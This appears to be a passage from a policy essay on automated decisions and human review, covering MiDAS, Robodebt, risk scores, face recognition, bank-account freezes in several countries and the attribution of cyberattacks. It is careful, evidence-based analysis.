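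The two groups of cases probably differed from the start. GovTech reports that the automated findings reached back as far as 2007, and that a consultant had warned of complications with records converted from an older computer system. Old cases would also have produced more unanswered questionnaires, since people move house and stop checking their accounts. The agency may have referred cases with stronger evidence to investigators, but it did not explain how it chose them. Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so the gap of 41 percentage points does not measure the effect of review.

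It is unclear who decided some of the cases. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. But the log for her case contained the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, and the case had moved through its final stages within seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in answers that Pak had written by hand two years earlier and opened the file. About four hours later, the software closed it with a finding of fraud.

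Many people handled Michelle Davison's case, and her file had employees' names beside every entry but one in the relevant period. The agency had mailed her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and the first notice of its decision came back undelivered. She gave the agency a new address by phone in December 2014. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January it issued another finding of fraud. The returned notice was evidence that she might not have received the questionnaire, but under the rules her failure to respond was enough for a finding of fraud. She won her appeal in 2017.

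One of the agency's consultants, CSG, had proposed a different design in which an examiner would review each decision the software recommended. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree with the software than to disagree. CSG also urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

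According to the 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's policy chief, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice was not followed. The director switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop a collection. When claimants phoned her unit with questions about the fraud finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

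From then on, only trained staff could decide that a claimant had committed fraud, but mistakes continued. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed. This figure includes cases that did not involve fraud, and people are more likely to appeal decisions that are wrong. The agency's explanation was that hearings often brought out facts it had not had before.

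### The cases against Michigan

The Associated Press (2017) reported that in January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money under the disputed findings until staff had individually reviewed and affirmed each one. In August 2017, the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan has also passed a law forbidding fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. Like the European rules, the law depends on the word "solely", but it applies the word to the evidence, so it requires more than a signature.

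Compensation took longer. In Bauserman's case, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that people could sue the state for damages over violations of its constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024. Only about 3,000 people shared the money, by Carr's count. The Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) explains that an earlier ruling had excluded everyone whose money the agency first took before 9 March 2015.

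The federal suit by Cole, Davison and others went less well. The Sixth Circuit allowed their due-process claim to proceed in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). By the time of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the evidence showed that the agency had sent the remaining plaintiffs notices and offered them appeals months or years before taking anything. The court granted two senior officials immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that such procedures were inadequate, but it did not decide whether they were.

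### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated the averaging error with annual income. It ran under several names from early 2015 to late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. Officials compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. When they could not account for a difference, they averaged the tax office's figure over time and used the result to calculate a debt. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. A Senate committee's report, reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw (2022), quotes a youth worker who rotated between day, afternoon and night shifts and found it impossible to report earnings accurately.

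The department had used tax records to find mismatches before. According to BTW Media, the main change was who had to find the evidence. Officials now expected recipients to enter their past pay or get records from their employers, and could use the average if they did not. Some of the supposed debts dated from 2010–11, so a person might need payslips from a casual job held five years earlier.

Catherine Holmes, commissioner of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface to its report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commission also found that the method, as used, was unlawful. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the commission found that the proposal that went to cabinet was misleading because it did not disclose that officials would use averages to determine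 what people were entitled to. Ministers were therefore poorly placed to catch the error too.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* recounts that the commission considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. That is fair, but the first version of the scheme was called the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process", and later versions gave staff a larger role. Officials would have stopped many of the false debts if they had been required to see payslips first, but very few if they had to accept the average. In this case, one competent review of the averaging rule would have done more good than thousands of checks that assumed the rule was sound. The commission also wanted the government to give people a clear way to seek review and to publish its business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

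The Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, and some of them killed themselves. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each.

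MiDAS and Robodebt were both rule-based software that did not learn from data. The American court described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Australian commission's description of a rigid system of business rules that could act only in specific, defined ways. The two systems are therefore no guide to how often a machine-learning model will be wrong, but they show what happens when staff must treat a program's inference as proof. A machine-learning model can produce inferences too, and its errors may be harder to find because nobody can read through its weights and spot a mistake such as dividing a year's pay by the number of weeks.

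### Call screeners in Allegheny County

In other agencies, staff see a score alongside their own information. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Screeners take the calls and decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, they have also seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the child. A statistical model trained on past cases calculates the score from public records about the family.

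For a time, a technical fault led the system to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low, without knowing which. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners had done. The fault gave them a rare chance to study naturally occurring errors in real cases.

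After the county introduced the tool, the screeners' decisions moved closer to its scores. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's records, so they had other information to compare with the score.

One limitation is that the study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, and the model can misjudge a family even when its inputs are correct. The screeners' decisions therefore show that they noticed faulty data, but not how often they would notice a faulty judgment by the model. They also followed some of the wrong scores. Still, the result is evidence that people do not inevitably defer to a score, and that requiring approval does not always stop them from disagreeing with one.

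### A judge in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge had to decide whether to release people after arrest on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a points formula that uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a person will miss court or be arrested again. In the other cases, the judge decided without it. The formula uses fixed weights, so it does not learn from new cases.

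Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Giving the judge the scores had little overall effect on the decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. The scores may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as high risk, but the researchers treated this evidence as only suggestive.

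That analysis cannot distinguish a judge who ignores a bad score from one who ignores a good score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) therefore tested, in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, whether the scores made the judge's decisions more accurate. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, but because the judge received scores in randomly chosen cases, the researchers could still estimate the difference in error rates between cases with and without a score. They found no improvement in accuracy. The formula alone did worse than the judge, and so did a large language model.

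In this trial, human judgment was worth keeping and the machine's advice added little to it. The judge had the arresting officer's account and could hear from the prosecution and the defence, none of which went into the formula. But the trial covers one county and very few decision-makers, so another judge might have relied on the scores much more. The judge also had to make a prediction, which no evidence can settle in the way a payslip can settle whether somebody has already committed fraud.

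### Face matches on London's streets

London's Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned passers-by, and machine-learning software compared their faces with a watchlist of wanted people. When the software flagged a match, officers compared the two images and decided whether the match was credible enough to stop the person. Fussey and Murray (2019) followed six of the ten trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, which records what happened to 42 matches.

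| What happened | Matches |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped someone who turned out to be the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |

Officers thus judged 26 matches credible, and identity checks confirmed eight. Their review helped somewhat, since 36% of completed stops led to a confirmed match, compared with 19% of all alerts. But if all sixteen rejected matches were false, the officers still accepted 14 of the 30 false matches whose outcome is known, or 47%. The untrained volunteers in the laboratory experiments accepted at most a quarter of false matches.

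The numbers are small, and street images are worse than passport photographs. The officers also had very little time before the person walked away. Fussey and Murray observed a presumption in favour of intervening, so officers tended to start from the system's match. Officers discovered the fourteen errors through new information, by stopping each person and checking who they were. That check usually takes minutes, which is far better than the years some people waited in Michigan, but it happens after the police have stopped an innocent person in public.

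The technology has improved a great deal since. In its annual report for the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted just over 2,000 alerts from more than three million faces, and ten of the alerts were false. The force reports this as a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Precision, the share of alerts that were correct, is more useful to an officer looking at an alert, and it was about 99.5%. These are the force's own counts, and they do not measure how well officers judge false matches. An officer may now go months without seeing one, and laboratory results suggest that the few false matches a stricter threshold lets through will be harder to spot.

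### Why some reviewers caught the errors

These settings differ most clearly in what other information the reviewers had. The Allegheny screeners had the phone call, and the Dane County judge heard arguments from both sides. The London officers took a second look at the same face and caught the rest of their errors only after an identity check. In Michigan, the information existed, but the process did not get it to the person deciding. When the agency re-examined its staff-assisted cases, 15% of the reversals came after it contacted the claimant and learned something new. Another 7.5% rested on information that the agency had received after the original decision but had not gone back to consider.

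Reviewers need the authority to act on the information they have. That authority depends less on whether a reviewer can click "reject" than on whether the agency accepts her reasons for doing so. A Michigan examiner might have suspected that Davison had never seen her questionnaire, but the rules still treated an unanswered form as fraud. Allegheny's screeners sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the score, but they could at least argue that the case in front of them was different.

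There is less field evidence on whether more time improves review. London's officers had only seconds and did poorly, but they also had little information, and no study here gave some staff longer than others to review the same cases. More time would probably not have helped the people MiDAS accused. The software allowed ten days or more for each reply, and the agency took over a year to decide some cases, time it could have used to phone the people accused.

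## Freezing accounts and other assets

Freezing an account gives an agency time to make such phone calls, because the money cannot leave while the agency investigates. The delay mostly burdens the owner. How long he waits and whom he can ask for his money depend on who froze the account.

### Five ways to block money

The details differ between countries, so each row of the table describes the rules of a particular place where there are any.

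| Kind of block | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | How the owner can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own hold (EU, from July 2027) | The bank | Knowledge or suspicion that the money is criminal | Until the bank has reported it and followed any instructions; if none come within three working days, it may pay | Complain to the bank, which must keep the report secret |
| Suspension by a financial intelligence unit (EU, from July 2027) | The national unit that receives banks' reports | Suspicion | 10 working days for a transaction, 5 for an account, longer in some countries | Go to court, at least where the country allows longer periods |
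| Court order (England and Wales) | A magistrates' court | Reasonable grounds for suspecting | Up to two years | Ask the court to vary the order or set it aside |
| Sanctions listing (UK) | A minister | Reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in the activity that the sanctions target | Until a minister revokes it | Ask the minister, then a court |
| Stablecoin issuer's block | A private company | Its own terms, a police request or a court order | No general limit | Ask the company or the authority behind the request, or sue |

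In some countries, including India, the police can also have an account blocked without going to court first.

Once a minister has put someone on a sanctions list, banks use software to check their customers' names against it, and this can stop the payments of anyone with a similar name. Someone matched by mistake needs an identity check, such as a comparison of birth dates. Asking the minister to remove the name would not help, because that person was never on the list.

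A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, built a function into their tokens that lets them stop an address from moving them. The owner still has the secret key but can no longer use it to move those tokens. The issuer often doesn't know who the owner is, so it can't ask them for an explanation. The freeze is only as reliable as the work of whoever linked the address to a crime.

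### Human intervention and time limits in the EU

From July 2027, a new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will require banks across the EU to hold back any payment they know or suspect to be criminal until they have reported it to the financial intelligence unit. A bank must weigh every relevant fact in its possession, but the article on reporting does not require it to look for new ones. If the unit sends no instructions within three working days, the bank may make the payment after assessing the risks, but does not have to.

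Paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows banks to make decisions using AI or ordinary automated processes, but only with data they gathered under the regulation's rules on checking customers. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report. Some decisions also require "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result.

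That last requirement applies when a bank decides:

- whether to take on, refuse or keep a customer;
- whether to carry out an occasional transaction, meaning one for somebody who is not a regular customer;
- whether to tighten or relax its checks on a customer.

The list does not include a hold on an existing customer's payment. If Colin Marsh had banked in Dublin, a person would have to take part in a decision to close his account, but this article would let software alone hold the payment he was trying to send. Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply if the hold affected him significantly.

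The gap is defensible for a hold of a few hours, which the staged model also leaves to software. But the article does not specify when a hold becomes long enough to need human review. After several months, Marsh would be about as badly off as if the bank had closed the account.

Where the article applies, it seems to require more than the GDPR. The GDPR requires that a person take a real part in the decision. Under the article, that person's part must also serve to make the decision accurate, so a reviewer who confirmed only that the software had followed its procedure would probably not meet this requirement. The weak point is the exception for suspicion reports, which could deny an explanation to the customers who have the most to account for.

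A companion directive limits how long national units can suspend transactions and accounts. Under the European Union's *Article 24 Suspension or withholding of consent* (2024), a unit may suspend a transaction for up to 10 working days and an account for up to 5 while it analyses the suspicion. The shorter limit for accounts makes sense because blocking an account also stops payments such as rent and wages. A country may allow longer periods if its unit also traces or seizes criminal assets, but it must then provide safeguards, such as a right to challenge the suspension in court.

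The directive does not expressly require that right for the shorter periods. A bank could hold a payment for three working days and the unit could then suspend it for ten, so a customer might wait two and a half weeks before any court had to consider the case. The unit must have the power to lift a suspension early once it no longer serves its purpose, but the text does not require the unit to use that power.

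### Orders in Britain and Singapore

In England, the court is involved at the start of the long freeze. 2 Hare Court (2026), a London barristers' chambers, explains that account freezing orders can also cover accounts with electronic money and payment institutions, so they can apply to an account with a payments app.

Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, an officer needs to suspect only part of the balance, but the order bars withdrawals from the whole account unless the court makes an exclusion. Suppose Marsh had £30,000 in the account, including the £18,400 from the company. Without an exclusion, he could not withdraw the other £11,600. The court can make an exclusion when it grants the order, before he has heard of the case. An exclusion can cover living expenses, business costs and reasonable legal fees for contesting the freeze, but it must not unduly prejudice a later attempt to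 forfeit the money.

Singapore freezes accounts for a different reason, to stop people from sending their own savings to a fraudster who has won their trust. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), a police officer may issue a restriction order on a reasonable belief that someone will pay a scammer. The police may do this only if the order is necessary to protect that person and other ways of convincing them have failed. By default, the order goes to the country's seven major retail banks and stops transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days.

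Singapore's police had issued only 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, about seven and a half months after the law took effect. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) records that ten recipients asked for money for daily expenses and the police approved all ten requests. One order had ended early, two had reached the maximum length and nine were still in force.

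With so few cases, an officer can talk to the person and the family before deciding, which would be much harder with thousands of flags a week. Secrecy also matters less, since the person who would benefit from a warning is the scammer and not the account holder. The appeal is the weakest part, because it goes to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, and the order stays in force during the appeal.

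### What courts have required

The American balancing test for procedure comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits had stopped. Judges weigh three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

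The Court held that George Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his payments stopped, partly because the decision rested on medical reports, which it considered fairly reliable, and partly because he could have a full hearing afterwards.

The second factor applies differently to a freeze that begins with an unreliable flag. Suppose the police freeze 1,000 accounts, 300 of which belong to innocent people, and let every owner send an explanation during the first week. An officer spends an hour on each of the 1,000 replies and clears 200 of the 300. The safeguard therefore takes five hours of work for each innocent person cleared, some of whom would otherwise have waited months. A hearing before the freeze would work much worse, because it would give the guilty time to empty their accounts.

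The test restrains governments. It generally does not apply to a private bank that acts on its own suspicion, so the bank's customers have to rely on their contracts and on ordinary statutes.

In February 2006 the US Treasury blocked the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while investigating whether it supported Hamas. The Treasury had not put the charity on a sanctions list. The assets were still blocked in August 2009, when a federal judge ruled in *KindHearts v. Geithner* that the Treasury had violated the constitution. He treated the block as a seizure, which required a warrant based on probable cause. He also found that the Treasury had not told the charity enough about the accusations or given it a meaningful chance to answer. This was one trial judge's decision, and other federal judges have held that a sanctions block is not a seizure. No software was involved, but a customer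 who knows only that his payment got a high score is as unable to defend himself as a charity that knows only that it is under investigation.

Europe's leading cases concern Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. A United Nations committee put him on a list of suspected al-Qaeda associates in October 2001, so the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze because nobody had told him the evidence against him or heard his side. But it left the freeze in place for up to three months so that officials could correct the procedure. The judges accepted that the authorities could wait until after a first listing to give their reasons, since a warning would let the person move his money.

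The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the committee's reasons and kept him on its list. In 2013 the court ruled in his favour again. It held that at least one of the reasons must have a sufficiently solid factual basis, and that the authority must prove the reasons if the person disputes them. The EU had produced no evidence for the allegations that Kadi denied. By then the UN had removed him from its list, eleven years after adding him.

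A risk score on its own would probably fail the 2013 test, because it contains no specific claim the authority could prove. A complaint from the company that paid Marsh would contain one.

### India's automatic trace

India has blocked accounts on a much larger scale. Its national platform, the Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System, connects police forces, banks and payment firms. When someone reports an online fraud, the system traces the money from account to account and marks as much of it as it can find.

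*Problem With CFCFRMS* (Kushwaha, 2026) describes an architecture firm in Kochi whose bank blocked more than ₹1.35 million in two accounts without notice. Bank staff would say only that a police cyber unit in Mumbai had asked for the block after a complaint from a man in Gujarat. The police did not answer calls or emails. The platform had marked the accounts automatically because they received money nine and ten steps down the money trail. One payment was an advance from a genuine client, and the other was a transfer from the firm's own account.

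A trace reaches more people the further it goes. If every account passed money on to two others, a single account at the first step would lead to 512 accounts at the tenth. Many of those would belong to people who had been paid for ordinary goods or services, such as groceries or an architect's work. The program can show that money moved from one account to another, but not whether the recipient knew where it came from.

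Kushwaha, a lawyer who handles such cases, believes that thousands of uninvolved people lose access to their accounts every day, with hardly any police review. He gives no count to support this estimate, and lawyers mostly see the cases that went wrong. He also considers the platform effective at stopping stolen money, and a fair assessment of the freezes has to include that benefit.

None of this requires AI, because following a payment means looking up records. Nothing in Kushwaha's account suggests that the platform learns from data. The problem resembles the one in Michigan, where staff treated a program's inference as proof.

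India's central bank has a machine-learning tool, MuleHunter.AI, to find mule accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen money, sometimes without the owner understanding what is happening. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, which built the tool, found that older systems with fixed rules produced many false positives. By November 2025 the tool was detecting about 20,000 mule accounts a month, according to Free Press Journal's *'AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month'* (2025).

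Asia Insurance Post reported that, when six banks were using the tool, an official said 90% of its alerts were correct, while 80% of alerts on other platforms were false. He described a person acting on the alerts. If the 90% rate still held at 20,000 alerts a month, about 2,000 of them would be wrong. The significance of the 90% figure depends on how the banks confirmed the alerts. If they counted an alert as correct whenever a bank then closed the account, the figure would partly measure how often staff agreed with the tool.

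MuleHunter flags accounts by their behaviour, while the tracing platform starts from a victim's complaint. No known evidence connects MuleHunter to the disputed freezes that reached India's courts in 2026. The Reserve Bank of India has been working on another platform that would give the paying bank a risk score for the recipient before each payment goes through. If this platform worked well, less stolen money would reach a tenth account.

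### The courts and the new procedure

India's Home Ministry issued a new procedure on 2 January 2026. Kushwaha writes that a block should now normally cover only the disputed sum, and that freezing the whole account should be an exception. Before, he says, a suspect ₹10 could block an account holding hundreds of thousands of rupees. An owner can complain to a senior police officer in the district, and the complaint moves up to another officer if nobody responds within 15 days. For frauds below ₹50,000, banks must lift the block after 90 days unless a court has ordered otherwise.

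The procedure is an administrative instruction without the force of a statute, and for much of 2026 the High Courts have dealt with freezes that did not fit its terms. In June, the Telangana High Court held that authorities cannot freeze an account indefinitely merely because of portal alerts, internal correspondence or informal electronic messages (Tangri, 2026, *'Money In Bank Account Is Property Of Account Holder'*). In July, the Madhya Pradesh High Court considered a freeze on ₹25 million of legitimate money over a suspect ₹980 (Pahwa, 2026, *MP High Court Issues Guidelines Against Mechanical Freezing Of Entire Bank Accounts*).

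In August the Allahabad High Court told banks to follow the ministry's procedure and ruled that a block cannot exceed the disputed amount (Upadhyay, 2026, *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts*). The court restored a Lucknow businessman's access to his accounts, except for a disputed ₹36,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Cybercrime probe cannot justify blanket debit freeze, says HC* (2026). That month Prasad (2026) reported similar guidelines for police and banks in Rajasthan in *Rajasthan High Court Issues Guidelines To Combat Blanket Freezing Of Bank Accounts*. The Rajasthan guidelines start from holding the disputed sum and leaving the owner the rest, according to Thyagarajan's *Rajasthan High Court lays down rules to prevent indiscriminate freezing*.

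In October, Delhi's High Court applied the idea to a bank's own decision, ruling that a bank cannot block a whole account over one small suspicious transaction without applying its mind to the case (Thapliyal, 2026, *Bank Can't Freeze Entire Account Over Small Suspicious Transaction Without Applying Mind*). This comes close to requiring human review, though a judge can more easily tell that a freeze was disproportionate than that the reviewer was inattentive.

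Distance makes these disputes harder to settle. *Tejhati Fl On Shop vs The Central Bank Of India & Ors* (Mukherjee, 2026), a Calcutta High Court order, concerns a business with an account in West Bengal. Police in Bengaluru, on the other side of the country, had registered a fraud complaint over ₹175,799 and say ₹89,415 of that money reached the business. Kushwaha points out that in such cases the investigating officer, and often the magistrate who can release the money, are in the state where the victim complained. The new procedure does little to solve this problem.

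In November the Allahabad High Court asked the central government to find a solution for people whose accounts stay frozen indefinitely after criminals misuse their personal details. *Allahabad High Court Asks Centre To Find Solution To Indefinite Freezing* (Upadhyay, 2026) reported the request ten months after the ministry issued its procedure.

### Thailand's merchants

In September 2025, shopkeepers in Thailand complained that banks had frozen their accounts after customers paid them with money that the police traced to scams. Some stopped taking bank transfers and asked for cash. An emergency decree on technology crime lets a bank block a suspect payment when a victim reports it. The victim has 72 hours to go to the police, who then have up to seven days to decide whether the block should continue. After the shopkeepers complained, officials promised to unfreeze merchants' accounts faster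 and to hold only the suspect sums.

As in India, the blocks followed a trail of payments through a system that the banks share. If the shopkeepers made a mistake, it was accepting payment from a stranger. Public accounts do not establish that a machine-learning model selected the merchants. The episode is therefore better evidence about automated tracing than about AI.

### Testing the safeguards

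Holding only the suspect sum would have left the owner of the ₹25 million with access to almost all of it. This approach also requires little judgment, because the complaint already states the amount. But it does not make the trace more accurate. The Kochi firm's bank seems to have blocked a specific sum from the start, and the firm still could not use ₹1.35 million for months.

Limiting a freeze to the disputed amount can also protect a criminal. A mule account may contain money from twenty victims, only one of whom has complained. If the bank blocks only that victim's ₹10,000, the mule can withdraw what the other nineteen lost. A freeze on the whole balance therefore needs evidence about the account as well as the payment, such as repeated deposits from strangers, with the money moved out within minutes.

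Automatic expiry is most useful for cases that nobody is working on. India's 90-day limit forces the police to get a court order or release the money, but it applies only to frauds below ₹50,000. Kushwaha notes that above that amount a block can last as long as the investigation, and he proposes that the police should need a judge's permission to extend it past 90 days. Requiring someone else's approval matters more than the number of days, because if investigators can renew a block themselves with a form, the maximum may become the usual length.

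Limits on the authorities do not necessarily bind the bank. A risk-averse bank can still refuse to pay after the EU's three days run out. In the United States, Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, says that Bank of America closed his account holding about $50,000 and had not released the money 18 months later. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that he is suing to recover the money and win protections for other customers. These are Horn's allegations, and there is no reason to assume that AI made the bank's decision. If the allegations are accurate, the freeze has lasted more than seventy times as long as an EU intelligence unit could ordinarily suspend an account.

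An allowance for living expenses prevents the worst hardship, and Singapore's figures suggest that people use it, but they have to apply for it. When a member of parliament asked about gentler limits, such as a cap on transfers, the ministry replied that banks would need to change their systems significantly and that it would not make this a priority. The allowance also reduces what a victim can recover if the frozen money was stolen. If a court lets Marsh draw £500 a week from the £18,400 and the case takes six months, £13,000 will be gone and the company will get back £5,400. Courts can avoid some of that loss by first releasing any money that isn't under suspicion.

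Business costs are harder to cover with an allowance than rent is. English courts can release frozen money for running a business, but a firm that has lost access to its only account may need the whole balance to pay for materials, and may also need to keep its customers from learning of the freeze. A quick decision on the freeze would help such a firm more than an allowance would.

If the decision-maker is named, the owner knows whom to persuade. The Kochi firm could not learn which order its bank was following, and Kushwaha observes that "a customer cannot defend himself against an instruction he cannot identify." A role and a reference number would be enough if officers feared reprisals. But a name does not show that anyone examined the case, as the Michigan files showed, so the officer should also have to record what she looked at besides the program's output. For a merchant ten steps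 down a trail, that might be an invoice or a delivery record. If the entry mentioned only the trace, a court would know that there had been no real review.

Compensation is the weakest safeguard in current law. The *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* allows it only if the authorities forfeit none of the money in the account, so an owner who loses £500 of £18,400 cannot claim for the freeze on the rest. An owner who forfeits nothing must still show a loss and exceptional circumstances. If the police obtained the order, police funds cover the payment. In the EU, the intelligence unit and its staff are not liable for a suspension, and a bank that reports in good faith is not liable for the report even if no crime took place.

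This protection exists because a bank employee who feared a lawsuit might not report a real launderer, and the public wants her to report on suspicion. But if nobody pays compensation for a mistaken freeze, the agency that imposes it has little financial reason to end it soon. A fixed daily payment from public funds, beginning after the first week or two, would give the agency a reason without exposing any individual to a claim. The payment might also lead agencies to release money too early, so it would have to be modest.

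### Warning criminals and losing victims' money

Investigators resist giving explanations more than any other safeguard. The Russian outlet BFM.ru's *Исследование* ("A study", 2026) reports research that found banks gave customers no reason for 20% of blocks. The researchers suggest requiring banks to label blocks that AI decided on. With a label, Marsh would know to ask for a human review, but not that he needed to explain the van.

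Investigators object that notice warns criminals, and they are right about notice given before a block takes effect. The new EU regulation forbids a bank from telling a customer that it is assessing his transactions, and the Court of Justice accepted in Kadi's case that authorities may impose a first freeze without advance notice.

Once the block is in place, the money cannot leave the account, and the owner learns that something is wrong as soon as a payment fails. Secrecy may still protect evidence on somebody's phone or money in accounts that the police have not found. Those are reasons to delay an explanation for days or perhaps weeks, and a judge could decide whether they apply. They do not justify making the firm in Kochi wait months to learn which payment was in question.

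Notice can also be brief. Kushwaha wants banks to write to the customer within 48 hours, naming the authority, the state, a reference number, the disputed amount and a complaints officer. If the bank asked where the £18,400 came from, a real launderer would learn almost nothing new. He would also have a chance to forge an invoice for a van, so the reviewer should check the answer with someone else. The company that paid Marsh could confirm the sale by phone.

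The other objection is that victims lose their money during review, because thieves move faster than officials. Holding the money immediately meets this objection as long as review follows soon. If there are too many holds to review in time, the authorities have to release suspect money or extend holds that nobody has examined. They could at least review holds on accounts that pay wages first, and stop tracing money after a few accounts unless a person approves each further step. Some stolen money would then escape at the fifth or sixth account, but the further a trace goes, the larger the share of people affected who have done nothing wrong.

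Victims also have reason to want a prompt review, because a block does not return their money. Kushwaha writes that people in India often learn that a bank has held part of what they lost, but then cannot get it back. Free Press Journal's *Relief for cyber scam victims* describes an online service that the government has since opened for such refunds. If the amount held in one bank account is ₹50,000 or less, the victim needs neither a formal police report nor a court order.

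Faster refunds make the accuracy of the trace more important. A mistaken hold can be lifted and the money returned to its owner, but a mistaken refund gives it to someone else. If the money is in the account of a shopkeeper who sold goods to the thief in good faith, both he and the victim are innocent, and tracing the money does not determine which of them should bear the loss. If the shopkeeper learns of the refund only afterwards, he has already lost both the goods and the payment.

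## Publicly naming a culprit

A bank can reopen a frozen account, but a government that wrongly accuses someone can only issue a correction, which may reach fewer people than the accusation did. Police forces, security companies and, more recently, AI companies also publicly name culprits. Many disputed attributions concern cyberattacks and cryptocurrency, where much of the evidence is computer records that software can search.

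### Three judgments in one accusation

Suppose Colin Marsh never changed the password on his home router, and attackers use the router to break into a hospital's network. The hospital's logs record his internet address. Software could correctly trace the attack to his router, but anyone who named Marsh as the attacker would be wrong. A full accusation combines three judgments, and software helps less with each successive one.

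| Judgment | What software can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine or wallet did the culprit use? | Match internet addresses, malware and payments against stored records | Whether the owner knew about it |
| Who controlled it? | Link accounts, working hours and reused tools into a profile of one operator | Whether somebody copied or planted those clues |
| Who is responsible? | Search and translate messages and other intelligence | Whether a state ordered the operation, tolerated it or knew nothing |

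The cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin observes that every type of attribution involves some factual uncertainty, but that naming the party ultimately responsible also raises legal and political questions. For example, data alone cannot establish whether a government that ignores hackers on its territory is to blame for what they do.

The Cipher Brief, an American outlet that covers intelligence, describes an attack carried out during Moscow business hours, through a Russian internet address, by people using a Cyrillic keyboard. Any hacker in Russia might leave those clues, with or without state support, and so might a foreigner posing as a Russian. The clues also corroborate one another less than they seem to, because a foreigner who faked one would probably fake all three.

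### How analysts reach a name

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) sets out the questions investigators should ask in a framework called the Q Model. Its technical layer covers how the intruders got in. The operational layer covers what kind of attacker could have mounted the operation, and the strategic layer covers who was responsible and why. Technical questions often have firm answers, but uncertainty tends to grow from the technical layer to the strategic one, since the code used to break into a computer rarely reveals a motive.

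Software works mainly at the technical layer, where it scans networks for known malware and suspicious addresses, and people then investigate further. In one case that Rid and Buchanan find convincing, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started from a hacker's online handle, "cpyy". Registration records connected the handle to a man named Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder called "office". Details in the photos led the researcher to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Two rival companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online personas.

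Evidence from outside a break-in can help investigators identify who was responsible. Rid and Buchanan use the word "aperture" for the range of sources available to an investigation. When foreign spies were found in US defence networks in 1998, military investigators added intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images to the forensic data. They also checked whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment at particular buildings. They attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, using sources that few private companies have.

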